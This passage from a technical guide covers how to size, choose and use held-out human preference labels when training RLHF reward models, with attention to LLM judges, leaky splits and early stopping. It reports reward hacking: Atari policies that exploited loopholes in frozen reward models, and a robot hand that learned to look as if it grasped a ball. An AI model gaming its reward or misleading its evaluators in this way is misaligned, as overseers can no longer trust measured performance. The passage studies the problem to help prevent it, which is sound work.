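√(variance of (judge result − human result) / n + variance of judge result / N).

With many judged pairs, the second term is close to zero. In the first term, the judge's result differs from the human's exactly when the two chose different answers. If they agree on a share a of pairs, the variance is at most 1 − a, and it equals 1 − a when the judge's errors raise measured accuracy as often as they lower it. With human labels alone, the variance is p(1 − p), or 0.21 at 70% accuracy. If its errors balance in this way, a judge that agrees with humans 85% of the time lowers the variance to 0.15, which saves 29% of the labels. One that agrees 75% of the time raises it to 0.25, so the developer would do better to ignore it. The variance is the same with or without the judge at 79% agreement.

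A tuned version avoids that loss by giving a weak judge less weight. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives sample sizes for a version that first predicts the human result from the judge's. If n* human labels would be enough without a judge, then with unlimited judged pairs the requirement falls to

n* × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the prediction and the human result. The table shows both versions for a 70% accurate reward model, with a very large number of judged pairs and a judge whose errors favour neither side. Apart from the 85%, the agreement rates are ones that Liu and colleagues measured, the lower two without human guidance and the 93% with it.

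| Judge agrees with humans on | Human labels needed, no tuning | Human labels needed, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 63% of pairs | 76% more | 1% fewer |
| 75% | 19% more | 16% fewer |
| 85% | 29% fewer | 41% fewer |
| 93% | 67% fewer | 69% fewer |

The tuned method does not need an enormous number of judged pairs. With the 85% judge, it matches the precision of 1,000 human labels by using about 600 human labels and 20,000 judged pairs, or about 640 human labels and 5,000 judged pairs. Kim gives an example with larger savings, in which 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings replace 200 human ratings. That example assumes that ρ² is 0.7, which here would require a judge that agrees with humans on 93% of pairs. A developer has to estimate ρ² from a pilot sample and will collect too few human labels if the estimate is too high.

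Kim also considers collecting a larger share of the human labels on items where the judge is weak. In the most favourable case shown, with ρ² at 0.8 for one kind of item and 0.1 for another, this saves up to 12.9% of the human ratings. With 0.6 and 0.3, it saves barely 2%, which may not justify the extra complication.

When a developer is choosing between two reward models, the judge needs to agree with humans on the pairs where the models disagree. A wrong verdict on one of these pairs takes a point from one model and gives it to the other, which changes the gap between their scores by two points. The untuned method therefore breaks even at 75% agreement and saves 40% of the labels at 85%. These pairs are probably harder for the judge than average ones, so a developer should measure agreement on them before relying on the saving.

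*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) argues that when the model under test is as good as the AI judge, correcting the judge's bias can at most halve the number of human labels needed. A judge may well be better than a small reward model, in which case the limit does not strictly apply. Still, in the setting of the table, even the tuned method saves more than half the human labels only when the judge agrees with humans on about 88% of pairs. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller than its theoretical limit.

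*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different correction. It adjusts the judge's figures using the judge's sensitivity (the share of human "yes" labels it matches) and specificity (the share of human "no" labels it matches). Depending on those rates and the true accuracy, the corrected estimate can be more or less precise than one from human labels alone.

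The correction also applies only to the judge it was computed for. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested successive versions of AI judges on four datasets. Most single-step upgrades brought no reliable gain, and stronger judges still favoured longer answers and answers in a particular position, though less than weaker ones did. Asking a judge the same question repeatedly added little when its errors were correlated. A developer who switches judges should therefore rerun all the pairs through the new one, including the human-labelled pairs, and recompute the correction.

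### Why theory offers no single best ratio

The calculations above give the number of labels to hold out. Statisticians have more often asked what share of a fixed dataset to hold out, and their answers range from half to almost nothing because they had different goals.

Holding out half the data often gives the most precise estimate of error. *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators* (Afendras and Markatou, 2015) examines which split minimises the variance of the estimated error in cross-validation, which splits the data many times and averages the results. For a broad class of loss functions, and for both linear and logistic regression, the best split puts half the data in training, whatever the data's distribution. The theory assumes far fewer parameters than observations, which is not true of a neural reward model. It also does not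 account for the quality of the model the developer will eventually use. A team that wants a good reward model as well as a measurement of it has little reason to give up half its labels.

Isabelle Guyon's rule from the 1990s estimates how much data to hold out for choosing among candidate models. The ratio of validation to training data grows with the square root of C/F, where C is the complexity of choosing among the candidates and F is the complexity of fitting one of them. More candidates therefore call for more validation data, and more complex models call for a smaller share of it. A common shorthand makes the validation share inversely proportional to the square root of the number of adjustable parameters. For a reward model with 8 billion parameters, that square root is about 89,000, so if the constant is near one, the shorthand would hold out less than one label from a set of 50,000.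 Parameter count is evidently a poor measure of complexity for a network that did most of its learning before it was trained on any comparisons.

In *Model Selection Techniques*, Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018) distinguish identifying the best candidate from finding one that predicts about as well as the best. They note that for the second purpose, it is acceptable if the winner is just the luckiest of several close competitors. Choosing a reward model nearly always has this second purpose, so the measurement doesn't need to show which of two near-equal candidates is better.

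Choosing between two models takes far fewer validation labels than proving that one is better. Suppose a developer picks whichever model scores higher. If the models are far apart, the choice will almost always be right, and if they are close, a wrong choice loses little accuracy. The average loss is largest, at 0.17 standard errors, when the true difference is about three quarters of a standard error. For two models that disagree on 10% of pairs, 200 validation labels limit the average loss to 0.4 points, and 1,000 labels limit it to 0.2. Proving a 2-point difference between them takes 1,960 labels.

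The best number of validation labels minimizes the sum of this loss and the accuracy the model loses when labels are withheld. If each doubling of the training data adds 1.1 points of accuracy, as Stiennon and colleagues found, that number is roughly (1.7 × n)^(2/3), where n is the size of the whole pool. This is about 660 labels out of 10,000 and 1,900 out of 50,000, so the best share falls from 6.6% to 3.9% as the pool grows. Comparing more candidates would raise these numbers.

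A similar trade-off arises in conformal prediction, a method that puts a range around each prediction and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. One part of the data trains the model and another sets the width of the ranges. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (Das, Yaghooti and colleagues, 2026) shows that the split giving the narrowest ranges depends on the model and the noise, and proposes estimating it from subsamples of the data. The reliability of the guarantee again depends on the number of labels in the second part, not on their share of the data. In the standard symmetric version, with 99 labels in that part, the ranges contain the true value at most one percentage point more often than intended.

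### Splits in practice and two worked choices

Projects differ widely in how much feedback they hold out. To be comparable, the margins in the table all assume 70% accuracy and independent pairs. The newest entry is *RIGHTDIFF*, a method for training reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer.

| Project | Training labels | Held-out labels | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
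| Christiano and colleagues, robotics | about 440 per network | about 260 per network | ±5.6 |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | about 3,500 per network | about 2,000 per network | ±2.0 |
| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari | about 4,300 | about 2,500 | ±1.8 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF, public split | 160,800 | 8,552 | ±1.0 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | up to 10,000 | 2,048 per task | ±2.0 |
| *RIGHTDIFF* | 55,000 | two public benchmarks | |

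The share of labels held out ranges from 37% in the early Atari and robotics work to 5% in HH-RLHF, but outside robotics the number of held-out labels is always between about 2,000 and 8,600. Roughly that many are needed to detect differences of one or two points between similar models.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 109,000 preference pairs from four sources. It used 50,000 for the first stage of training and 5,000, chosen because they were difficult for the model, for the second. It measured accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, public benchmarks that allow comparison with other teams' models. But almost half of the pool went unused in training, so setting aside a random sample of 2,000 pairs before any filtering would have had very little effect on the reward model.

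For a team with 1,000 labels, holding out 200 is reasonable. The figure of 1.1 points per doubling does not apply to a pool this small, so suppose the team's own learning curve shows 3 points. Training on 800 labels then lowers accuracy by about one point. The 200 labels measure accuracy to within 6.4 points, which is enough to detect a model that is close to guessing. Using them to choose between two candidates loses at most 0.4 points on average. Splitting them into 100 for validation and 100 for a final test would give each a margin of 9 points, too wide to be of much use. The team should decide in advance whether it needs to choose a model or report its quality, and use all 200 for that. It can then retrain on all 1,000 labels to recover the lost point, though the measured accuracy will describe the earlier model. If a judge that agrees with humans 85% of the time is available, the tuned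 correction makes the 200 labels as informative as about 340.

A team with 50,000 labels can set aside 2,000 for validation and another 2,000 for a test set. Holding out this 8% of the pool lowers the reward model's accuracy by about 0.13 points, and retraining with the validation labels recovers half of that loss. The validation set can detect a 2-point difference in accuracy between models that disagree on 10% of pairs. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the smallest true difference it can detect rises to 3.3 points. A team that expects to choose between models about one point apart, and needs to be confident of the result, should increase the validation set to 8,000 labels. The two sets then take up a fifth of the pool, and the loss in accuracy rises to about 0.35 points.

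## Which comparisons to hold out

Suppose 20 labellers have given a team 10,000 comparisons on 2,000 prompts over five weeks. The team could hold out a random fifth of the pairs, every pair from 400 of the prompts, every pair from four of the labellers, or every pair from the last week. Each choice sets aside about 2,000 labels, but the same training recipe would probably lead to a different held-out accuracy with each.

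Holding out random pairs tests whether the reward model can rank more outputs for prompts it has seen, as judged by labellers whose judgments it was trained on. Holding out all comparisons for some prompts or from some labellers also tests it on new prompts or new people. Holding out the last week of comparisons tests it on whatever changed that week, which often includes the policy that wrote the outputs. In use, the reward model will score a changing policy on prompts that mostly have no labels, so accuracy on random pairs usually overstates how accurate it will be.

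### Several pairs from the same prompt

Labellers often rank several answers to one prompt so that they read the prompt only once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank four to nine answers at a time for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

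A random split of these pairs leaks information. Say a labeller ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and one of the six pairs goes into the validation set while the other five go into training. If the held-out pair is A and C, the training labels already include A over B and B over C. A model that has memorised those two labels will score A above C without having learned anything about what makes an answer good. The same happens if the held-out pair is A and D or B and D. In the remaining three pairs, the answers are neighbours in the ranking, so the other labels don't determine their order.

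A model that only memorises its training data therefore gets half of these held-out pairs right for certain and half of the rest by luck. Its validation accuracy is 75%, but it would be 50% on new prompts. With one pair held out from each ranking of K answers, the model's validation accuracy is 1 − 1/K, or 89% for nine answers. Real reward models memorise less than this, but developers often choose between candidates one or two points apart, and a leaky split favours the one that memorises more.

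When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each answer appeared in up to eight updates. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together fixed this and greatly improved validation accuracy. The team could detect the overfitting because its training and validation prompts came from different customers. If the two sets had shared prompts, memorisation would probably have raised the validation accuracy and hidden it.

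"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" splits its data by customer because one person may send many versions of the same request. It also removes prompts that share a long opening and keeps at most 200 prompts per customer. None of this requires extra labels, so a developer has little reason to split by comparison pair instead.

Whole prompts do make the test set less informative than its size suggests. If each prompt contributes m pairs, and the model's results on two pairs from one prompt have a correlation of ρ, then n pairs are worth about

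n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 100 prompts, 36 pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,600 pairs are worth 800. A developer who is buying labels only for testing should usually buy one pair from each of many prompts.

### Familiar and unfamiliar labellers

A reward model can also learn the tastes of particular people. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues split labellers from their team of about 40 contractors into five groups. They trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had held out each group once. The models predicted the choices of held-out labellers with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for the labellers they were trained on.

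Two of the training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a familiar labeller about as well as a colleague would have. The 2.8-point drop for unfamiliar ones is small but larger than most effects of withholding labels. At the 1.1 points per doubling that Stiennon and colleagues found, a developer would have to discard about five sixths of the training data to lose as much. (The paper's account of the test leaves open whether the 72.4% comes only from comparisons the model had not seen. If it doesn't, part of the gap is ordinary overfitting.)

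The gap could be wider for a product's actual users, because they haven't passed the screening test or worked from the instructions that the five groups shared.

Whether to hold out labellers depends on whose judgement the reward model should predict. If three doctors set the standard for medical answers, new labels from the same three doctors are a fair test. If the labellers represent the public, the developer should hold some of them out. The number of held-out labellers then limits the test's precision. If the model's accuracy varies from labeller to labeller with a standard deviation of 5 points, a test on four labellers has a standard error of at least 2.5 points, however many pairs each judges. Splitting the labellers into groups and holding out each group in turn, as the InstructGPT team did, tests on every labeller.

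Holding out both prompts and labellers takes planning. If prompts were assigned to labellers at random, reserving a fifth of each leaves only 64% of the comparisons for training. Another 4% have both a reserved prompt and a reserved labeller, and the remaining 32% have one but not the other. A team can keep 80% for training if, from the start, it gives the reserved prompts to the reserved labellers and the other prompts to the other labellers.

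### Pairs chosen because the model was unsure

Some teams spend their labelling budget on the pairs the reward model is least certain about. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they planned to label, ran three reward predictors on each pair, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Labels chosen this way may be good for training, but they give a misleading measure of the reward model's accuracy.

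Suppose the reward model ranks 55% of the most uncertain tenth of pairs correctly and 75% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 73%. If the team labels only the uncertain tenth and holds out a random fifth of those labels, it will measure an accuracy of about 55%.

The error also changes over time. Each new round of selection picks the pairs that are hardest for the latest model, so accuracy on new batches can stay at 55% while accuracy on ordinary pairs rises from 73% to 78%. Selection also makes comparisons between models unfair, because the selected pairs are the hardest ones for the model that guided the selection, but not necessarily for another model of equal overall quality.

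A developer can correct for the selection by weighting each label by the inverse of its pair's chance of being chosen, if that chance is known for every pair. A pair with a 1-in-50 chance then counts five times as much as one with a 1-in-10 chance. This fails if the developer takes strictly the top tenth, because the other pairs had no chance of being chosen. Drawing the held-out pairs at random before the selection begins is simpler.

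Random pairs may be no worse for training either. Christiano and colleagues compared their selection rule with random choice and found that the rule impaired performance in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that the rule did no better than random choice and slowed training, so they chose all their clips at random. Any random subset of their labels was therefore representative of the clips available at the time.

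### Later batches

A split by time trains the reward model on labels from the early weeks and tests it on those from the latest week. This resembles actual use, because the model always scores outputs that appear after its training labels. It can also expose gaps in the training labels that a random split would reproduce in the test set. In the 2017 Atari experiments, the contractors worked at an uneven pace, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that this had concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the games. A random fifth of those labels would have had the same concentration.

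A fall in accuracy on the latest batch is hard to interpret, though. If a model scores 70% on held-out pairs from earlier weeks and 64% on the newest week's, the policy may have changed, the vendor may have brought in new labellers, or the team may have rewritten the instructions. The team can narrow this down by having the current labellers judge some of the old held-out pairs under the current instructions. If accuracy falls to 64% there too, the cause is the labellers or their instructions; if it stays at 70%, the cause is the new prompts or outputs. About 600 pairs are enough to detect a six-point fall four times out of five if old and new labels differ on 27% of pairs, as two InstructGPT labellers' would.

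### When the policy moves away from the labels

The main objection to a random split, whether by pair, prompt or labeller, is that it tests the reward model on the kinds of output that people have already labelled. Policy training then searches for outputs with higher scores, and these may look quite different. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score every longer answer higher. The held-out answers have the same range of lengths, so the rule works on them too. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, and at those lengths, adding more text doesn't improve them.

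Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the labels at the beginning of training, using as many labels as in their normal runs. The resulting policies performed poorly, producing endless rallies in Pong, for example. The reward predictor had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the policies maximised that part.

Labels from a whole training run are not always enough either. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though having a good reward model from the start should have made the task easier. The new policies had exploited loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose dramatically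 while the game score collapsed.

In two of those games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the reward model's training loss had been fairly close to the lowest the labels allowed, so the loss didn't reveal the problem. A random validation split would probably have missed it too, because the clips would have come from the original policy's run, and the loopholes lay in behaviour that became common only when a new policy trained against the fixed reward model.

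Gao and colleagues measured how the damage grows. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, keeping 10% aside to compute validation loss, and then optimised a policy against each proxy. As the optimisation went on, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

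One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The gain in gold score closely followed the formula

gain = αd − βd².

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the selected answers differ from the policy's usual ones. For best-of-n, d² = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The table compares two hypothetical reward models, both with α = 1.

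| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gain with β = 0.2 | Gain with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 1.65 | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

With four answers to choose from, the two models are almost equally useful. With 60,000, the first still provides most of its peak gain and the second provides almost none. Held-out pairs from the original policy resemble the four-answer case, so two models could differ only slightly on those pairs but greatly when there are many more answers to choose from.

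Ordinary validation was still of some use to Gao and colleagues. They suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data, and their results gave weak evidence for this. But all their proxy reward models came from one model family and were trained on error-free labels, so the pattern may not hold between reward models with different origins.

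Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more labels raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. A single pass over four times as many labels helped a lot, but four passes over the same labels did not help. In a setup like this, a team that held out 1,000 of its 2,500 labels would train on only 1,500 and could end up with a reward model barely better than chance. The threshold may not be general, because larger models did not need many fewer labels to pass it, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI.

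Holding labels out of a large pool does little harm on this measure too. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They tested each proxy on 128 prompts outside the training data and recorded the highest gold score it reached with up to 8,192 answers to choose from. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, withholding a fifth of the 300,000 comparisons loses about 3% of the improvement between the smallest and largest training sets.

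The pattern held, with a looser fit, when noise made a third of the labels differ from the gold model's ranking. But every prompt contributed 300 pairs, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve therefore shows the value of adding prompts, and a team that withholds a fifth of its pairs but keeps all its prompts in training might lose even less. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the pattern with human labels or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

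### Labelling the policy's own outputs

A developer can measure the shift by collecting fresh labels on the policy's current outputs, then correct it by training on those labels. In the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, loopholes persisted only when the reward model was frozen. When labelling continued, the annotator soon saw clips of exploitative behaviour, and training on the new labels lowered the reward model's scores for it.

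Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels for each, the final gold score rises by

β × d × ln(k),

where β is now the coefficient for reinforcement learning. Going from one round to four adds 1.39βd, and it takes sixteen rounds to add as much again. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up, and it must break down when the rounds become very short. They derived it from their formula and did not test it.

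The developer's choice of which outputs to pair determines what fresh labels measure. Pairing two outputs from the current policy tests whether the reward model can still rank the outputs it now has to score. Suppose its accuracy was 70% on 400 held-out pairs from the original policy and is 60% on 400 pairs from the current one. The difference is three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. Detecting a five-point fall with 80% power would take nearly 1,400 pairs from each policy. Some fall is normal even if the policy has found no loopholes in the reward model, because a trained policy's answers tend to resemble each other and close pairs are harder to rank.

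The developer can also pair an output from the current policy with one from the original policy on the same prompt. The difference between their scores implies a probability that people will prefer the new one. If the scores imply that people will prefer the new outputs 85% of the time, but they do so only 60% of the time, the policy has improved much less than its score suggests. If people prefer the new outputs less than half the time, the policy has become worse. With 200 such pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 60% from 85%.

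The team can test the reward model on each new batch of labels before training on it, so the test takes very few labels away from training. But the labels arrive late. In the human experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, people labelled clips about every six hours, and the policy trained for roughly 1.2 million steps in between. Even with continuous labelling, the game score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose.

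People can also miss the fault. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. Fresh labels from people watching the same misleading view would have confirmed the high score.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Held-out accuracy is useful to the extent that a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. This is expensive to check because each reward model needs its own policy, and people have to compare the policies' outputs. Frick, Li and colleagues did this for nine reward models while building a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024).

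They had an open language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all the answers. For each prompt, the answer it scored highest became the good example, and another of the 16 became the bad one. The team then trained a separate copy of Llama on each of the nine datasets. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the nine copies and three models without this training.

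A reward model's accuracy on human comparisons was the best predictor of how people rated the policy trained with it, with a correlation of 0.77. The test set had 16,038 pairs, with votes from 6,120 people. More elaborate measures did worse. For example, how well a reward model reproduced the human ranking of 20 language models had almost no correlation with the quality of the policy trained with it.

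The figure of 0.77 is uncertain because it comes from only nine reward models, and its 95% range runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures on many kinds of prompt, and the highest of many correlations is partly due to chance. The differences between policies were also small. The best of the nine would beat the worst in about 56% of votes, and four scored slightly below the Llama model they started from, though within the margin of error.

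The result from Frick and colleagues supports held-out accuracy as a guide when optimisation is mild, but is weak evidence about heavy optimisation. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy to favour the good example in each pair. The reward model only picked those examples from Llama's original answers, so training could not exploit its weaknesses over millions of steps.

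Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted the policy's performance slightly better than average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Nine models are too few to establish such a small difference, but the team's explanation, that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain, is plausible. A developer should therefore check accuracy for each type of prompt. With 2,000 held-out labels spread evenly over six types, the margin of error for each type is about 5 points, which is small enough to reveal a serious weakness.

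*RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to the best-known public benchmark, reports that its accuracy score is a strong guide to how well a reward model will work in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, it finds that a good score is necessary but not sufficient, because the outcome also depends on details of the training setup that a general benchmark cannot capture.

### What a public benchmark can replace

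A public benchmark can replace a developer's own labels for an initial screening. A ready-made reward model that scores badly on a broad benchmark is hardly worth testing further. *RewardBench 2* supports using benchmark scores to choose a reward model for best-of-n sampling, at least in some settings.

The ranking may be useless among strong candidates. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with human ratings of the trained policies. This suggests that a developer should give little weight to a lead of a few points near the top. It does not show that RewardBench fails to separate good models from bad ones, because the team had deliberately chosen reward models that did well on it. Some reward models may also have been trained on benchmark questions, a risk the team acknowledges for its own benchmark.

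For reinforcement learning, *RewardBench 2* advises developers to train a new reward model in their own workflow using the top model's recipe, instead of using the finished model. The new model is trained on the developer's own labels, and the developer still needs held-out labels to test it.

A program can supply some of those labels for tasks where it can check the answers. Frick and colleagues collected 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts in mathematics, coding and other subjects with verifiable answers, and tested whether reward models picked correct ones. On one set of coding problems, many reward models showed overoptimization with no more than 32 answers to choose from. A developer can repeat this test on the current policy without paying a labeller. However, the test predicted human ratings less well than accuracy on human comparisons did, since people do not always prefer the correct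 answer. It also cannot cover tasks such as advice or creative writing, where no program can tell which answer is better.

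## Detecting and limiting overfitting, with a validation split and without one

A team first uses its held-out comparisons during training, computing the model's loss on these validation pairs every few hundred updates and plotting it next to the training loss. Both fall at first because the model is learning patterns that also hold for new pairs. Later the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss levels off and then rises, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Validation accuracy may show no sign of overfitting at this stage.

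### Why the loss can rise while accuracy stays flat

Accuracy depends only on which answer the model scores higher, while the loss also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose the human preferred answer A, but the model scores answer B higher by 1. The loss on that pair is 1.31. If further training widens the gap to 4, the loss rises to 4.02, but accuracy stays the same because the model still ranks the pair wrongly.

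The table extends this to a whole dataset, using a simplified model that ranks every training pair and 70% of the validation pairs correctly, with the same gap between the two scores in every pair.

| Gap between scores | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.22 | 70% |

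At a gap of 2, the model still ranks 70% of pairs correctly, but its validation loss is already worse than 0.69, the loss of a model that gives every answer the same score.

Whether to stop on loss or accuracy depends on how the developer will use the scores. If the reward model only picks the best of several answers, only the order of the scores matters, so accuracy is the closer measure. In reinforcement learning their sizes matter too, because the policy learns to trade several small rewards for one large one. Ranking the wrong answer higher by a wide margin can then do more harm than doing so by a narrow one, and only the loss distinguishes the two. The loss is also more sensitive. With 200 validation labels, the rise in loss from 0.61 to 0.73 in the table is about 3.5 standard errors, while accuracy doesn't change.

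Part of a rise in loss can be harmless, though, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number can change the loss but not the best policy. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a constant spread before training the policy, which cancels any change in scale. A developer who does the same can multiply each saved copy's scores by whatever constant gives that copy the lowest validation loss before comparing the copies. In the table, every row would come out at 0.61, so the model has become overconfident but its ranking is no worse. If the loss still rises after rescaling, the scores have deteriorated in more than scale. It is therefore sensible to stop training when the rescaled validation loss is lowest, with accuracy as a second check.

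The level of the loss is harder to interpret than its direction. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who watched a delivery van move around a grid. The team used the task's true reward function and fitted only its scale. The loss on unseen comparisons was 0.62 under the usual assumption that people choose by the reward collected in each clip, and 0.57 under the team's alternative assumption that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible decisions. So even a perfect reward function can have a validation loss not far below 0.69.

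Developers usually act on the curves by stopping early. They save a copy of the model at each check, end training when the validation loss has not improved for several checks, and keep the copy with the lowest loss. This requires only one training run and little extra computation.

### Adjusting the penalty with held-out labels

Christiano and colleagues used their held-out labels to control the strength of regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Their main method was an L2 penalty, which adds a coefficient times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. A larger coefficient pulls the parameters closer to zero, so it takes stronger evidence to make the model score two clips very differently.

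During training, the rule checks whether the validation loss is between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, as it should be. If the training loss is 0.40, that range is 0.44 to 0.60. A validation loss of 0.66 suggests overfitting, so the rule raises the coefficient. A validation loss of 0.42 suggests that the penalty is stopping the model from learning things it could safely learn, so the rule lowers the coefficient. If the validation loss is within the range, the rule leaves the coefficient unchanged.

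Ibarz and colleagues used the scheme and published its settings. The coefficient started at 0.0001 and changed by 0.1% per learning step whenever the validation loss was outside the band, so it would take about 700 steps to double. The reward model trained on 6,250 batches between rounds of policy training. If each batch counts as a step, the coefficient could change about 500-fold in one round.

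The rule works well in the simplified model from the table. When the validation loss reaches 1.5 times the training loss, at a gap of just under 0.7, the validation loss is within 0.01 of its minimum. But the rule controls only the ratio of the losses, which doesn't measure quality. A reward model with a training loss of 0.60 and a validation loss of 0.80 is inside the band, although it is worse than one that scores everything equally. A reward model with losses of 0.30 and 0.50 is much better but falls outside the band.

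Ties weaken the rule further. Each tied comparison has a loss of at least 0.69, however good the model is, so if 60% of the comparisons are ties, the average loss cannot fall below 0.42. A training loss of 0.47 and a validation loss of 0.62 would have a ratio of 1.3, well inside the band. Yet the validation loss would be four times as far above the minimum as the training loss. Ibarz and colleagues report a high proportion of ties in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two of the three games in which a new policy exploited a frozen reward model. The rule may have been too lenient in those two games, although the paper doesn't test this. A team whose comparisons include many ties should subtract the minimum from both losses and choose a new band for the ratio of the results.

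The rule needs few labels. For a model that is right on 70% of pairs with a gap of 1, about 130 validation labels measure the loss with a standard error of 0.04, a quarter of the width of the band from 0.44 to 0.60. About 500 labels would halve that error. Ibarz and colleagues eventually held out 2,500 labels, far more than the rule needed. The split was more useful at the start. Their smallest schedule, which they ran only with synthetic labels from a program, began with 83 labelled pairs. About 31 of these were available for validation, so the standard error would have been about 0.08.

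### Did the penalty help?

Christiano and colleagues tested the penalty by removing it and keeping only dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it relies less on any one feature. They ran this version five times on each robotics task, with 700 synthetic labels, and three times on each Atari game, with about 5,500. They plot the resulting policies' performance but give no summary number for this version and don't mention it in their discussion.

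Even a clear result would be weak evidence of the value of the held-out labels. The synthetic labels contained no mistakes, so the model had less noise to fit than it would with human labels. The models also still used dropout, and those in the Atari runs used batch normalization (which standardises the signals inside the network). It would be more useful to compare a penalty adjusted on held-out labels with a fixed penalty on a model trained with every label, but neither paper reports this comparison.

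Most of the other protections in these experiments do not require a split during training. Ibarz and colleagues used dropout and batch normalization, added random noise to the screen images and penalised large predicted rewards. Like Christiano and colleagues, they also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would be right by luck, so the assumption allows for 5% of labels being wrong. Ibarz and colleagues' annotators mislabelled 5 to 10%, so the 5% allowance was, if anything, slightly low.

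This last protection does not always help. Knox and colleagues added a random-answer rate to their preference models and fitted it to the data, but the loss on unseen comparisons stayed at 0.62 and 0.57. Those models had almost no other parameters to fit, so they had little risk of overfitting to wrong labels, a risk that is much higher for a large network.

### How closely should the model fit its training labels?

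A low training loss can mean that the model has learned the task or that it has memorised the labels, and a high training loss can be just as ambiguous. Ibarz and colleagues compared their reward models' training loss with the minimum that the ties allowed, but they did not plot the validation loss.

| Games | Training loss compared with the minimum |
|---|---|
| Beamrider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | fairly close |
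| Hero, Q*bert, Seaquest | 50% to 100% above |
| Enduro | more than four times as high |

The policy played Enduro, a racing game, better than the human expert who had supplied the demonstrations, even though Enduro looks like the worst failure. Points build up continuously with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by one point, and the synthetic labels recorded a preference between them. The reward model ignored most of these differences and learned the important events, such as crashes. Its predicted reward was highly correlated with the game score.

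Training until the loss approached its minimum would have forced the model to fit distinctions that barely mattered. With human labels, many of these distinctions would be pure noise. Training loss alone is therefore a poor guide to how long to train, although some developers without a validation split have to rely on it.

### Training for a single pass

Teams that train language models often avoid overfitting the reward model by using each comparison only once. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model for a single pass over the data because further passes quickly caused overfitting and clearly worsened the validation loss. Meta's researchers also trained Llama 2's reward models for one pass because their earlier experiments showed that longer training could lead to overfitting.

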